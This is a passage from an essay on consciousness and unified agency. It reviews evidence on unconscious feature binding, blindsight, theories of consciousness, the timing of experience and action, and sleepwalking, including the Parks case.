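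Longer awareness tests would reduce the role of luck, but researchers have tended to use more trials to measure the effect they hope to find. Stockart and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 12 studies that used, on average, about 82 trials to check awareness and about 335 to measure processing.

### The features of one object

Keizer, Hommel and Lamme (2015), in *Consciousness is not necessary for visual feature binding*, tested whether people bind the tilt of a small striped patch to its location when masks keep them from seeing it. Hommel had earlier developed a way to detect binding from response times. After seeing a left-tilted patch at the top of the screen, people tend to respond more slowly to a left-tilted patch at the bottom, which repeats only the tilt, than to a patch that repeats both tilt and location or neither. Repeating one feature seems to call up the whole earlier combination.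 If the brain had stored the two features separately, repeating one should only help. Keizer and colleagues concluded that people bound tilt and location automatically even when they were unaware of the patch.

This counts against the claim that all binding requires experience, but tilt and location are among the easiest features to bind. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to lines of one tilt in one small part of the scene, so fixed wiring already combines the two features. A better test of Pearce's idea would use arbitrary pairs, such as a colour and a shape, that the brain is unlikely to have stored in advance.

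Patients with brain damage provide some evidence about such pairs. People with unilateral neglect, which often follows damage to the right parietal lobe, fail to attend to things on their left. Treccani (2018), in *The Neuropsychology of Feature Binding and Conscious Perception*, points out that words and pictures on the neglected side can still affect what these patients do. A word can't do this unless the brain has put its lines and angles together correctly. Treccani and colleagues also tested a patient who had to respond to the colour of a central target. The patient didn't notice a second stimulus beside the target, but it changed the response times, and the change depended on both the second stimulus's colour and whether it was on the left or right.

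Treccani concludes that there are several kinds of binding. The brain can assemble the parts of a shape, or features that usually go together, without attention or awareness. It may need attention to pair an arbitrary colour with an arbitrary shape, and Treccani finds no evidence that patients do this when they are unaware of where the features are. The evidence fits this claim better than Pearce's broader one, but the claim leaves open whether such pairing depends on attention or on experience.

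Researchers have disagreed for longer about illusory shapes. If three black discs each have a wedge missing and the gaps face one another, people see a bright triangle that isn't there. *Perceptual Grouping without Awareness* (2012) used continuous flash suppression and found that discs arranged this way emerged into awareness sooner. It argued that the brain therefore groups the discs before the person sees them. *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context* (2016) concluded the opposite.

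More recent work suggests that the answer depends on how the experimenters hide the discs. *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms* (2025) compared masking with the attentional blink, the half-second or so after spotting one target when people often miss another. The researchers made the task equally hard in both conditions and used scalp recordings of electrical activity to work out what the brain was registering. Simple contrast showed up in the recordings after about 80 milliseconds in both conditions. Signs of the triangle, at about 200–250 milliseconds, were weaker under masking but not during the blink.

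So masking may stop the brain from combining the parts, whether or not combining them requires awareness. If so, the many failures to find unconscious integration with masks are weaker evidence than they seem that integration requires awareness. The attentional blink has the reverse problem, because a person who misses the triangle may have briefly experienced it without being able to report it. Block's distinction between experience and access was meant to describe this possibility.

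### Sight with sound

Baars has argued that the brain needs consciousness to combine information from several senses. This is plausible because sights and sounds reach different parts of the cortex, so combining them takes longer connections than combining two parts of an image. The evidence is mixed.

In the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching lips say "ga" tend to hear "da". *Information integration without awareness* (Mudrik, Faivre and Koch, 2014) describes an experiment that hid the lips with continuous flash suppression. Lip movements that didn't match the sound still slowed people's responses to what came next, so the brain had processed them to some extent. But the lips no longer changed the sound people heard.

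Even the slowing doesn't show that the brain combined two unconscious signals, because people consciously heard the sound. On Baars's view, a conscious sound is available throughout the brain, including wherever the hidden lips are processed. Showing that integration can happen without help from consciousness requires hiding both signals. Experimenters have tried this with digits, showing one too briefly to see and playing another too faintly to hear. Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues (2021), in *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited*, report that people had to practise with digits they could see and hear before their brains registered whether the hidden ones matched. A later study reported that people could form associations between hidden written and spoken words without such practice.

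The effect of practice suggests that consciousness may help to set up a connection that later works without it. Similarly, masked chess positions in which a king was in check influenced the responses of expert players but not novices. The experts had consciously studied thousands of positions, so a configuration that a novice would have to work out was probably familiar to them.

### Objects, scenes and words

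The most ambitious claims are about meaning. In 2011 Liad Mudrik and colleagues used continuous flash suppression to hide photographs from people's awareness. Photographs containing an object that didn't belong, such as a watermelon in a basketball game, emerged into awareness sooner than ordinary ones. The researchers inferred that the brain had related the object to its surroundings before the person was aware of the photograph.

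There were reasons to doubt this even before anyone repeated the experiment. Mudrik, Faivre and Koch suggested in 2014 that the brain might recognise the general scene and then fail to identify a round green object that didn't fit. That failure could draw attention to the photograph without the brain ever relating a watermelon to basketball. The measure is also ambiguous, because when someone reports seeing a picture depends partly on what happens after it becomes visible.

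In 2016 Pieter Moors and colleagues tried to reproduce the result and found no conclusive evidence for it. A second finding was that masked photographs with an odd object slowed people's responses to the next picture. Natalie Biderman and Mudrik reported in 2018 that this didn't replicate either, and their statistical analysis favoured there being no effect. Odd scenes did take longer to process when people briefly saw them, even if they didn't notice what was odd. So people could relate an object to its scene without realising it, but only if they had seen the scene.

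Claims about unconscious reading had a similar history. In 2012 Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that people unconsciously detected nonsense in hidden phrases such as "I ironed coffee". Hirschhorn and colleagues cite a later study that failed to reproduce the effect with four- or five-word sentences, or even with two-word phrases.

Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (2025), in *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, tested a simpler relationship, using pairs of pictures that go together, such as a camera and a tripod, or that don't, such as fireworks and chewing gum. In the first two experiments, people judged whether a visible pair was related after seeing, or failing to see, another pair of the same kind or the opposite kind. The other three measured the N400, a brain response that is normally larger when meanings don't fit together.

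| Pairs | People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible** | 12 | Response time | 164 ms faster after a pair of the same kind |
| **Masked** | 25 | Response time | No difference (1,415 and 1,414 ms) |
| **Masked** | 24 | Brain response | No difference found |
| **Masked less heavily** | 45 | Brain response | No difference found |
| **Visible** | 12 | Brain response | Clear difference |

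In the last two experiments, the pairs were still on screen for 30 milliseconds, but the researchers made them visible by lengthening the gap before the mask from 10 to 200 milliseconds. People then classified 85% of the pairs correctly, so 30 milliseconds was long enough to take in the relationship.

These experiments are careful, but they don't show that awareness is needed specifically for processing relationships between objects. Palgi and colleagues found no sign that the masked pictures had any effect, and they acknowledge that the brain may have failed to identify even the individual objects. The longer gap that made people aware of the pictures also gave the brain more time to process them before the mask interrupted, so either awareness or the extra processing could explain the difference.

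A newer experiment kept the masking constant and varied what people had to do with the hidden word. In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?*, Remiszewski, Łacny and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people to make decisions such as whether a friend should hire someone. The only relevant word, at the end of a sentence, was masked. In the simplest condition, that word was enough to decide, as when Edward was either "clever" or "stupid". In the second, people had to compare the word with something they had just read. For example, Mary wants to hire a physicist, and John is either a physicist or an accountant. In the third, Mary wants someone with a science degree, so people also had to infer that a physicist has one.

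Chance was 50%, and participants chose correctly 58% of the time in the simplest condition, 54% in the second and 52% in the third. When asked whether masked strings were real words, they were right 51% of the time. When the final word was visible, they chose correctly about 94% of the time.

Only the first two results were reliably better than chance, but the second and third differed too little to show that unconscious processing stops at inference. The second condition doesn't show two unconscious pieces of information combining, because Mary's preference was visible and participants deliberately kept it in mind. An accuracy of 54% would also be too low to reliably guide behaviour such as running a firm or walking around furniture.

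### How far does integration without awareness go?

Mudrik and colleagues proposed in 2014 that the brain can integrate information without awareness over small "windows" but needs consciousness for larger ones. A window can be a distance, a length of time or a difference in meaning. For example, two street signs are closer in meaning than a street sign and a puzzled face. Hirschhorn and colleagues compared this proposal with studies published since 2013 and found that it fitted best for meaning. Integration across space generally worked over less than 3 degrees of the visual field (about the width of three fingertips at arm's length), and results were mixed above 4 degrees. One study of integration over time found that words were integrated only over short intervals, while two others found integration over 1.3 and 3.3 seconds using tasks that relied less on meaning.

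This is a reasonable summary of the positive reports, but Hirschhorn and colleagues accepted each study's own interpretation and didn't assess whether its effects were statistically reliable. The hypothesis is also hard to refute without an independent measure of the gap in meaning, because researchers can always attribute a missing effect to a large gap.

Failed experiments might also hide real effects. If a prime speeds up half the participants and slows the other half, the average effect can be zero although everyone processed it. Yaron and colleagues (2025) looked for this in 26 earlier null results from 470 people and found no reliable sign of it. The same approach did find such effects among 136 null results from other fields, so it seems able to detect them. This makes it more likely that many of the 26 null results are genuine. Schreiber and colleagues (2025) have collected 426 experiments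 on unconscious meaning and attention in a public database, which should make it easier to see how much the results depend on the method.

The evidence supports the view that the human brain can combine the parts of a shape, and probably a feature and its location, without the person being aware of them. There is little good evidence that it can combine two unfamiliar things that the person doesn't see. This doesn't show that consciousness does the combining, because the methods used to hide things also weaken the signals.

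### Walking past obstacles and posting a card

Outside these experiments, unseen information seems to have much larger effects. T.N., a doctor, lost the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain after two strokes and was blind on standard tests. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported filling a corridor with boxes and other objects, then asking him to walk down it without his cane or any warning about the obstacles. He walked around all of them, and by de Gelder's later account he thought he had gone straight down the hall. Neurologists call such abilities blindsight.

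D.F. lost the ability to recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues showed her a slot set at different angles. When they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as the slot, without reaching for it, she was often far off. When they asked her to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as her hand moved forward and did almost as well as people with normal vision. Goodale and Milner concluded that one visual pathway, running towards the temporal lobe, serves recognition and conscious perception, and another, running towards the parietal lobe, guides movement.

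Later work suggests that D.F.'s abilities depended more on other information than they had seemed to. In 2012 Thomas Schenk reported that her grip stopped matching the size of objects when she couldn't touch them at the end of the reach. Milner and Goodale replied that everyone's movement system needs occasional feedback from touch to stay calibrated. D.F. could also see colours and textures and knew there was a slot in front of her, so her case concerns a lack of awareness of the slot's angle, not of the whole scene.

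Phillips extends his point about caution to blindsight, which he thinks is severely degraded conscious vision. On this view, a patient can deny seeing a light and still do well when forced to choose, because her visual signal is weak and she is cautious about reporting it. Suppose she receives some amount of visual evidence at each moment, averaging 0 without a light and 1 with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If she says "I see it" only when the evidence exceeds 2.5, she will report about 7% of the lights and almost never report one that isn't there. If the experimenter instead shows a light in one of two intervals and makes her choose between them, she only has to pick the interval with more evidence, and she will be right about 76% of the time.

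Phillips adds that some patients describe something when questioned closely, such as a vague sense of movement. In a commentary on Phillips's 2021 paper, Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau agreed that caution can explain some findings and that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. But they argued that awareness in blindsight is still clearly worse than one would expect from the patients' ability to discriminate, and that this gap is what matters.

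Cautious reporting explains answers about flashes of light better than it explains how T.N. walked around obstacles, since nobody asked him to report them. Degraded conscious vision could still have guided him. He might have had faint impressions that he didn't attend to or remember, as Armstrong's truck driver may have had of the road. T.N. would behave in almost the same way whether his vision was unconscious or faintly conscious. Phillips makes a more general point in *Better methods won’t achieve consensus in consciousness science*, a reply to Stockart and colleagues, arguing that researchers would go on disagreeing even if everyone followed Stockart and colleagues' recommendations, because the dispute is about theory.

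Even if T.N. and D.F. had no experience of what guided them, both were awake and doing something they had agreed to do. Their cases, like that of the skilled typists, are therefore weak evidence against claim B.

### What three theories predict

Global workspace theory, a version of the workspace view that Roelfsema drew on, holds that the brain's specialised systems work separately and unconsciously except when a network linking the front and sides of the brain shares information between them. It therefore predicts that unseen information can have local effects, such as putting lines together, but that the brain will have difficulty holding it for several seconds, passing it from one system to another or using the result of one step in the next. Remiszewski and colleagues' results broadly fit this, although their second condition suggests that an unseen word can interact to some extent with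 what a person has in mind. Supporters can accommodate that. According to *Unconscious multisensory integration* (2024), a recent version of the theory allows some integration across the senses of information that could become conscious but hasn't yet.

Integrated information theory, which List used to assess groups, allows the brain to combine some information outside a person's experience. It identifies that experience with the part of the brain that has the most integrated information. Mudrik and colleagues describe two ways the theory could explain integration outside that part. Signals could pass in one direction only, with no feedback, in which case there would be no integrated information in the theory's sense and no experience. Or a smaller system could integrate some information alongside the main one. According to the theory, the smaller system would then have a little experience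 of its own, which the person couldn't report.

So "integration" in the theory isn't what experimenters measure with priming. Its supporters have said that a brain might need no integration, as they define it, to judge whether a scene makes sense. Whether watermelons affect people who can't see them is therefore almost no evidence for or against the theory, and the theory doesn't explain why people need awareness to perform any particular task.

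Ezequiel Morsella proposed in 2005 that consciousness is needed to reconcile competing plans for the skeletal muscles, the ones people can move voluntarily, but that the brain can bind features or turn one stimulus into one response without it. He pointed out that much integration never becomes conscious. People hear the combined sound in the McGurk effect but don't experience the conflict that produced it, and the muscles of the gut and the pupil coordinate without anyone's awareness. But when someone holds their breath underwater, one system presses them to inhale while another holds the breath. Both systems need the same muscles, and the person feels the conflict acutely. People feel a similar conflict when they carry a hot dish across a kitchen.

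This theory fits D.F. and T.N. well, since D.F. had no competing urge to turn the card the other way. It also gives claim B a specific causal form. Human brains would need experience when one body has to do one of two things, which is also when Korsgaard thinks an agent needs unity. But the examples show only that people are conscious of such conflicts, not that consciousness resolves them. A conflict over breathing is urgent and lasts many seconds, and anything urgent and lasting is likely to become conscious.

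Unseen stimuli can also interfere with voluntary movements. Simon van Gaal and colleagues found that a masked signal not to press a button could slow people's responses and sometimes stop them. Morsella could reply that the plan to press was conscious, so only the signal to stop was unconscious. A harder test for the theory would be a person with no experience who settles a conflict between two movements, but masking can't create such a case.

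The Cogitate Consortium tested the first two theories directly in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). Supporters of both theories helped agree the predictions in advance. Researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull.

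Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would carry information about an image for as long as the person saw it, and would stay synchronised with one another during that time. Some of these areas tracked how long the image lasted, but the researchers didn't find the sustained synchrony. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the contents of experience and respond strongly when an image appeared and again when it vanished. The researchers could tell from prefrontal activity whether someone was looking at a face or an object, but they found little information there about some other details people clearly saw, such as which way a face was turned. They also found no general burst of activity when the image vanished.

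The results partly supported both theories, and their supporters disagree about how serious the failures are. The experiment has little bearing on integration without awareness because everyone could see every image. It compared theories about where and when the brain represents what people see, and didn't test which tasks the brain can do with images people don't see. It also didn't test Morsella's theory, and no participant had to choose between two movements that needed the same muscles.

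## Does coordinated action depend on a unified sense of now?

To catch the sliding cup, the woman has to reach for where it is now, but all her information about it is slightly out of date. The scrape of the saucer reaches her later than the light does, although her brain then processes the sound faster. Signals from her fingertips travel the length of her arm, while signals from her forehead travel a few centimetres. This suggests an argument for claim B, that a single perspective needs consciousness:

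1. Information about one moment reaches the brain at different times.
2. To act on it, an agent must treat some of it as belonging to the same moment.
3. The moment she uses is the one she experiences as the present.

Nobody disputes step 1, and step 2 seems right in some form. Consciousness enters only at step 3.

Strictly speaking, the present has no duration, yet people seem to see an arm waving and hear one note give way to the next. William James therefore held that the experienced present, which he called the "specious present", lasts a short time. *Temporal Consciousness* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) describes three models of it. On the cinematic model, experience is a series of stills. On the retentional model, each experience is momentary but also represents the recent past. On the extensional model, the experience itself stretches over time, as the melody does.

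Bertrand Russell noticed that temporal unity, in which people experience successive things together, need not extend across a whole sequence. Someone who hears three quick notes may hear the second as following the first and the third as following the second, although the first has gone from her experience by the time the third sounds. So even with temporal unity, a person has a series of overlapping nows rather than one now containing everything.

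### How loose is the experienced present?

People press a button about 30–40 milliseconds sooner for a sound than for a flash. Sound takes about 29 milliseconds to travel 10 metres, so at roughly that distance the two delays cancel. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel called this distance the horizon of simultaneity. A handclap should therefore register first as a sound at one metre and first as a sight at 30 metres, but people usually notice no mismatch at either distance. They also tend to fuse a voice with moving lips over a window of about 200 milliseconds, mostly when the voice lags the lips.

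Even when two features of one object change at the same time, people can perceive the changes at different times. In the 1990s Konstantinos Moutoussis and Semir Zeki showed people a checkerboard that switched between red and green and between moving up and moving down, and asked which colour went with which direction. *Area V5* (2015), a review by Zeki, reports that people perceive a change of colour about 80 milliseconds before a simultaneous change of direction. If the board is red while it moves up and green while it moves down, and both switch together every 250 milliseconds, it will seem to keep moving down for about the first 80 milliseconds of each red period. The colours and directions will seem to match only if the direction changes about 80 milliseconds before the colour.

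Why this happens is less clear. Shin'ya Nishida and Alan Johnston suggested that a change of direction is harder to register because it is a change in how position is changing. Moutoussis (2012) replies in *Asynchrony in Visual Consciousness and the Possible Involvement of Attention* that on a monitor this delays motion by only one extra frame, about 14 milliseconds, when the observed gap was about 100. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* points out that the response times of different visual areas in macaques differ by no more than 20 milliseconds, which is also too little to explain the gap. The lag is probably not just a difference in how quickly signals arrive.

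Some evidence for the asynchrony doesn't rely on judgements of timing. After watching red patterns that mostly move up, people tend to see illusory downward motion in a red pattern. *Asynchronous processing in vision* (2001) found that this aftereffect was consistent with a pairing of colour and motion different from the one on the screen.

Later events can also change how people perceive earlier ones. In an experiment by Frank Geldard and Carl Sherrick, a machine tapped a person's arm five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm. People felt the taps hop up the arm in equal steps, starting with the second. When the machine stopped after the first five, they felt all five at the wrist. So where people felt the second tap depended on the later taps near the elbow and on the upper arm.

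David Eagleman and Terrence Sejnowski found something similar in vision. When a light flashes beside a moving ring, people see the flash lagging behind the ring. The flash's apparent position depended on what the ring did in roughly the next 80 milliseconds, not on how the ring had been moving beforehand.

### Is there a moment at which an experience happens?

In *Time and the Observer* (1992), the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne argue that the brain has no single place where everything comes together and is experienced on arrival. They call the idea of such a place the Cartesian Theater, after Descartes, who thought it was the pineal gland. Different parts of the brain register different things at different times and keep revising them. If a sound reaches one region before a flash does, and the flash reaches another region before the sound, the order of arrival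 can't determine which one the person experienced first.

Their main example is an experiment by Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau. A red spot appears briefly, and 200 milliseconds after its onset a green spot appears nearby. People report one spot that moves across and turns green halfway. But the brain had no information about the second spot's colour until that spot appeared.

Dennett and Kinsbourne consider two explanations. In the "Stalinesque" one, the brain holds back the red spot, makes up the missing motion and then produces a single false experience, like a show trial. In the "Orwellian" one, the person accurately experiences two still spots, and then a false memory replaces the true one. She would sincerely report the same thing either way, so nothing she says could favour one explanation over the other. Both also allow the same events in the brain and differ only in which of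 them were conscious. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that this is "a difference that makes no difference", and that there is no exact moment at which the content became conscious.

The weak point is the inference that, because nobody could find out which explanation is true, there is no fact about which one is. Someone who thinks experiences can occur and vanish without trace will say that one explanation is true and we can't tell which. But they must then accept experiences that even the person having them could never detect.

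The philosopher Barry Dainton, who defends the extensional model, takes the Stalinesque side. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpreting Temporal Illusions*, he suggests that the visual system may take 80–100 milliseconds to settle on one coherent version of events before any experience occurs. If so, nobody experiences the still red spot. This preserves a definite stream of experience, but the gap between Kolers and von Grünau's spots was about twice that long, so their case would require a longer delay. Rick Grush objects that such a delay would put an animal at a disadvantage. Arstila, in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, adds that it fits poorly with what is known about how fast the brain processes signals.

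Ian Phillips has a different reply. He holds that stretches of experience lasting several hundred milliseconds are basic, and that what someone experiences at an instant depends on the stretch that contains it. This would explain why a later flash matters. But it also makes the experienced present longer, and so less useful for timing a catch.

Dennett and Kinsbourne limit their argument to very short intervals. If a woman remembers seeing a guest who wasn't at Sunday's party, they agree that she didn't see him there. So their argument leaves open whether a person who remembers nothing of several minutes' activity was conscious at the time.

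### Does the hand wait for experience?

If experience takes shape late and keeps changing, an agent who relied on it to guide movements would move badly. In 1986 Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc tested whether people rely on it in this way. They asked people to point at a target and sometimes moved it by a few degrees during the rapid eye movement towards it, when people are very bad at noticing such changes. The participants didn't notice the change, but their hands went to the target's new position, even when they couldn't see their hands.

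Chua and Enns (2005) point out that people who noticed their reach bending could in principle have inferred that the target had moved. People are largely insensitive to their own eye movements, but they know that they are moving their hands and can see and feel where their hands go. The information that redirected the hand therefore didn't automatically become part of what people perceived about the target.

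When people do notice the change, they notice it late. *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness* (Castiello and colleagues, 1991), which describes the "tah!" experiment mentioned earlier, reports that the hand's acceleration peaked 107 milliseconds after the movement began if the object jumped as the hand set off, compared with 120 milliseconds if it stayed put. People said "tah!" 420 milliseconds after the jump. Correcting the reach took just as long when they didn't have to speak, and speaking took just as long when they didn't have to reach, so neither task delayed the other.

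The 420 milliseconds include the time it takes to speak. Dennett and Kinsbourne estimate that carrying out an intention to speak takes about 100 milliseconds, and subtracting that still leaves more than 200 milliseconds between the correction and the awareness. People may also have been aware of the jump earlier and taken time to decide to say so. The experiment therefore gives only the latest time at which people could have become aware of the jump.

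*Automatic adjustments toward unseen visual targets during grasping movements* reports a later experiment that did not need to establish when people became aware of a change. An object briefly changed size or orientation as people reached for it, and a mask then covered the change. People saw only the mask, yet their grip began to turn or widen 250–300 milliseconds after the change. Phillips's worry about cautious reports applies here too, since people may have had a faint experience of the change. But step 3 requires the grip to depend on that experience, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it does.

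### Predicting the present

If control of the hand doesn't depend on the experienced present, it must handle late signals in some other way. Dennett and Kinsbourne think it would be a mistake to hold back early signals until slower ones arrive, because signals from the forehead would always have to wait in case they were needed alongside signals from the toes.

In "Time and the Observer", Dennett and Kinsbourne compare the brain to the British Empire before the telegraph. In their example, diplomats sign a peace treaty in Belgium on day 1, and troops in New Orleans who haven't heard about it fight a battle on day 15. News of the battle reaches Calcutta on day 35 and news of the treaty on day 40, but the commander there can still work out the right order because the letters are dated. The brain probably has no dates to attach to its signals, but it could match them by content, as a film editor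 can align a soundtrack by matching the bangs to the slamming doors.

Matching signals still yields only an accurate picture of the past. For the present, engineers and neuroscientists use the idea of a forward model, a process that takes a copy of each command to the muscles and predicts its result. Suppose the woman's hand is moving towards a cup 40 cm from where it started. Her brain last sent commands that should have moved the hand 6 cm and then 4 cm, in two steps of 50 milliseconds:

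| Signal | Age | Reported position | Movement since then | Estimate for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sight of the hand** | 100 ms | 20 cm | 6 + 4 cm | 30 cm |
| **Feeling in the arm** | 50 ms | 25 cm | 4 cm | 29 cm |

Averaging the two estimates puts the hand at 29.5 cm, with 10.5 cm to go. If her brain treated the sight of the hand as current, it would move the hand a further 20 cm and overshoot by 9.5 cm. Delaying the feeling in the arm to match the sight would make the signals simultaneous, but both would then be 100 milliseconds out of date.

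Step 2 therefore needs a small amendment. An agent has to relate all the signals to the time at which her movement will take effect, but she doesn't have to treat them as simultaneous when they arrive. The calculation in the table relates them in this way with no reference to experience, and a robot arm could do the same. Eagleman and Sejnowski make a compatible suggestion, that training the motor system to catch a ball could compensate for delays without the person seeing the ball any earlier.

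A person's movements may not all share a single "now". Dennett and Kinsbourne argue that each task has its own deadline, and that information is useful if it arrives before then, in any order. Robert Efron found that people can easily tell apart two sounds that differ only in the order of their parts, even when the parts are too close together for the listener to say which came first. So one system in the brain can use an order that the person can't report.

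There is also little evidence that the brain has a master clock. The philosopher Gerardo Viera points out that magnetic stimulation of the frontal cortex disrupts timing over seconds, while stimulation of the cerebellum disrupts timing over milliseconds, and that no known brain injury completely abolishes the perception of time. Coordination depends on the conversions agreeing whenever two systems have to work together, as with the football punter's eyes, hand and foot.

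The experienced present may still play a role in slower activities. A musician who comes in after another player's phrase, or someone who waits for a pause before speaking, may well rely on hearing a succession of sounds as a succession. Carlos Montemayor proposes a similar division between a "sensorial present", which marks stimuli as simultaneous and is only access conscious, and an experienced present, which lasts from about half a second to three seconds.

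### The moment of decision

People might still need a conscious now to start an action, even if they don't need one to steer it. Benjamin Libet's experiments are the usual evidence against this. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a hand whenever they felt like it while watching a spot go round a clock face, and then to report where the spot was when they first felt the urge. Scalp electrodes recorded the readiness potential, electrical activity that builds up slowly before voluntary movements. When people hadn't planned the movement in advance, the build-up began about 550 milliseconds before it, and the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet concluded that the brain begins to initiate a voluntary act before the person has any awareness, or at least any "recallable" awareness, of intending it. People may therefore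 have felt an earlier urge and forgotten it.

The reported time depends on judging that the urge and the position of the spot were simultaneous, and people get this kind of judgement wrong with colour and motion. The spot took 2.56 seconds to go round, so an error of 80 milliseconds would shift its reported position by 11 degrees. An error that size could seriously affect the 200-millisecond figure but couldn't account for a gap of 350 milliseconds.

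A more serious objection concerns what begins at 550 milliseconds. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain's readiness to move drifts up and down at random, and that a movement starts when it happens to cross a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, its change over a short time d*t* is

d*x* = (*I* − *kx*) d*t* + noise

where *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. If *I* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, the activity hovers around 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, it needs a lucky run of noise to get there.

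Researchers see the readiness potential by lining up many movements and averaging the brain activity before each one. The average therefore includes only stretches of activity that ended by crossing the threshold, and these tend to rise towards the end. Averaging a river's level over the days before each flood would likewise show a smooth rise, even though a flood was not yet certain when the rise began. On this account, the brain becomes committed to moving only near the end, at about the time when people report the urge to move.

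Researchers still disagree about the details of such models, and *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) questions how they should be understood. But other work also counts against reading the early build-up as a decision. *Probing for intentions* (2025) concludes that the build-up doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) reports that recent experiments suggest the build-up is missing before deliberate choices that have consequences. *The performance of mind* (2026) stresses that Libet's participants had already consciously agreed to move at some point.

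Libet's figures are therefore a poor objection to Bayne's claim that volitions are conscious. They don't support step 3 either, because on Schurger's account a random fluctuation can determine when a person moves, whether or not the person experiences that moment as now.

### Pulling an action towards its effect

In 2002, Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras used the same kind of clock to measure when people perceived an action and its effect. People pressed a key, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later, and reported when one or the other had happened. The researchers compared these reports with reports of a keypress or a tone on its own. On other trials, magnetic stimulation of the brain made a hand muscle twitch before the tone.

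| | Movement seemed | Tone seemed | Apparent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary keypress** | 15 ms later | 46 ms earlier | 189 ms |
| **Twitch caused by stimulation** | 27 ms earlier | 31 ms later | 308 ms |

Haggard and colleagues called the shortening "intentional binding", and many researchers have since used it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions. The effect seems to suggest that acting and experiencing a unified present are closely connected.

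The shortening may have more to do with cause and effect than with intention. If the brain assumes that causes and their effects occur close together, it should shift uncertain estimates of their times towards each other. According to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024), the shortening disappeared when experimenters led people to believe that the press hadn't caused the tone. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* (2022) reports that better-controlled studies find comparable shortening without any intended action, and that intention makes little or no difference. It adds that causal inference also explains the result with the twitch, which people have no reason to connect with the tone.

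Researchers still disagree about whether binding measures the implicit sense of agency. *Implicit and explicit sense of agency in individuals with obsessive-compulsive tendencies* (2025) cites a substantial body of work in which only voluntary actions produce binding, while *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) calls this use of binding a misinterpretation.

Whichever side is right, the effect is awkward for step 3. The keypress seems later because a tone follows it, but the tone sounds a quarter of a second after the finger has moved, so the experienced time of the press can't have guided that press. It could influence the next one, if people use how close together two events seem to judge what they have caused.

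## Are sleepwalkers unconscious, and how much can they do?

Sleepwalkers may be a better test of claim B, that a single perspective needs consciousness, than awake people who have agreed to do a task. Sleepwalkers sit up, talk, walk and occasionally do much more, and on the traditional view they experience nothing while doing so. If that view is right, a sleepwalker who finds her way to the kitchen has a single perspective without consciousness, and B is false.

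Sleepwalking is a disorder of arousal, a partial awakening from non-REM sleep. It usually begins in the deepest stage, which is marked by large, slow brain waves. The other main disorders of arousal are confusional arousals, in which a person sits up or looks around, seeming bewildered, and sleep terrors, in which they seem terrified and may scream. Up to 13% of children and 2% of adults are affected, according to Amacker, Veneruso and colleagues (2026) in *Shared local brain dynamics in pediatric and adult non-rapid eye movement parasomnias*.

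### How sleepwalkers came to count as unconscious

People have described dreamlike experiences during sleepwalking since the eighteenth century. *Psychiatry* (1905), a note in a medical journal, tells of a man of 31 who, driven by a fear he couldn't control, climbed out of his bedroom window and down three storeys, clinging to a copper water pipe. He remembered every detail afterwards. (Nobody recorded his brain activity, so he may have had some other condition.)

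Doctors largely stopped taking such stories seriously in the 1960s. *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams* (Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to the first recordings of brain activity during sleepwalking. The recordings showed that episodes began in slow-wave sleep, which researchers then thought was largely dreamless, so they concluded that sleepwalkers were largely unconscious. Henri Gastaut and Roger Broughton called the condition an "ambulatory automatism".

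That conclusion depended on the assumption that non-REM sleep is dreamless, but people woken from it often report dreams. In 1974 Charles Fisher and colleagues questioned people immediately after sleep terrors and heard reports of vivid experiences in 58% of cases and vague ones in 7%. In later surveys, 66–94% of adults with disorders of arousal could recall an experience from at least one episode, compared with about a third of children. These surveys asked about a whole lifetime, though, so the percentages include people who remembered an experience from only one episode out of 200.

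The older view has survived anyway. *Adult NREM Parasomnias*, a clinical review, describes the episodes as occurring "with the absence of conscious awareness".

### The man who drove 23 kilometres

The same view decided a murder trial. In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks drove 23 km to the home of his parents-in-law near Toronto. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law, then drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992) records that he got on well with his parents-in-law and that several of his relatives had sleep problems. Parks said he had been sleepwalking throughout. A jury acquitted him, and the court upheld the acquittal.

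Five medical experts, including Broughton, testified for the defence that Parks had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution called no experts. One defence expert called the attack "an unconscious activity, uncontrolled and unmeditated". If the experts were right, a sleepwalker can drive to a particular house, which means staying on the road, avoiding other cars and making the right turns in the right order. Grant and Spitz (1993), in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism*, complained that nobody had asked whether these were the actions of a "directed, if not conscious, mind".

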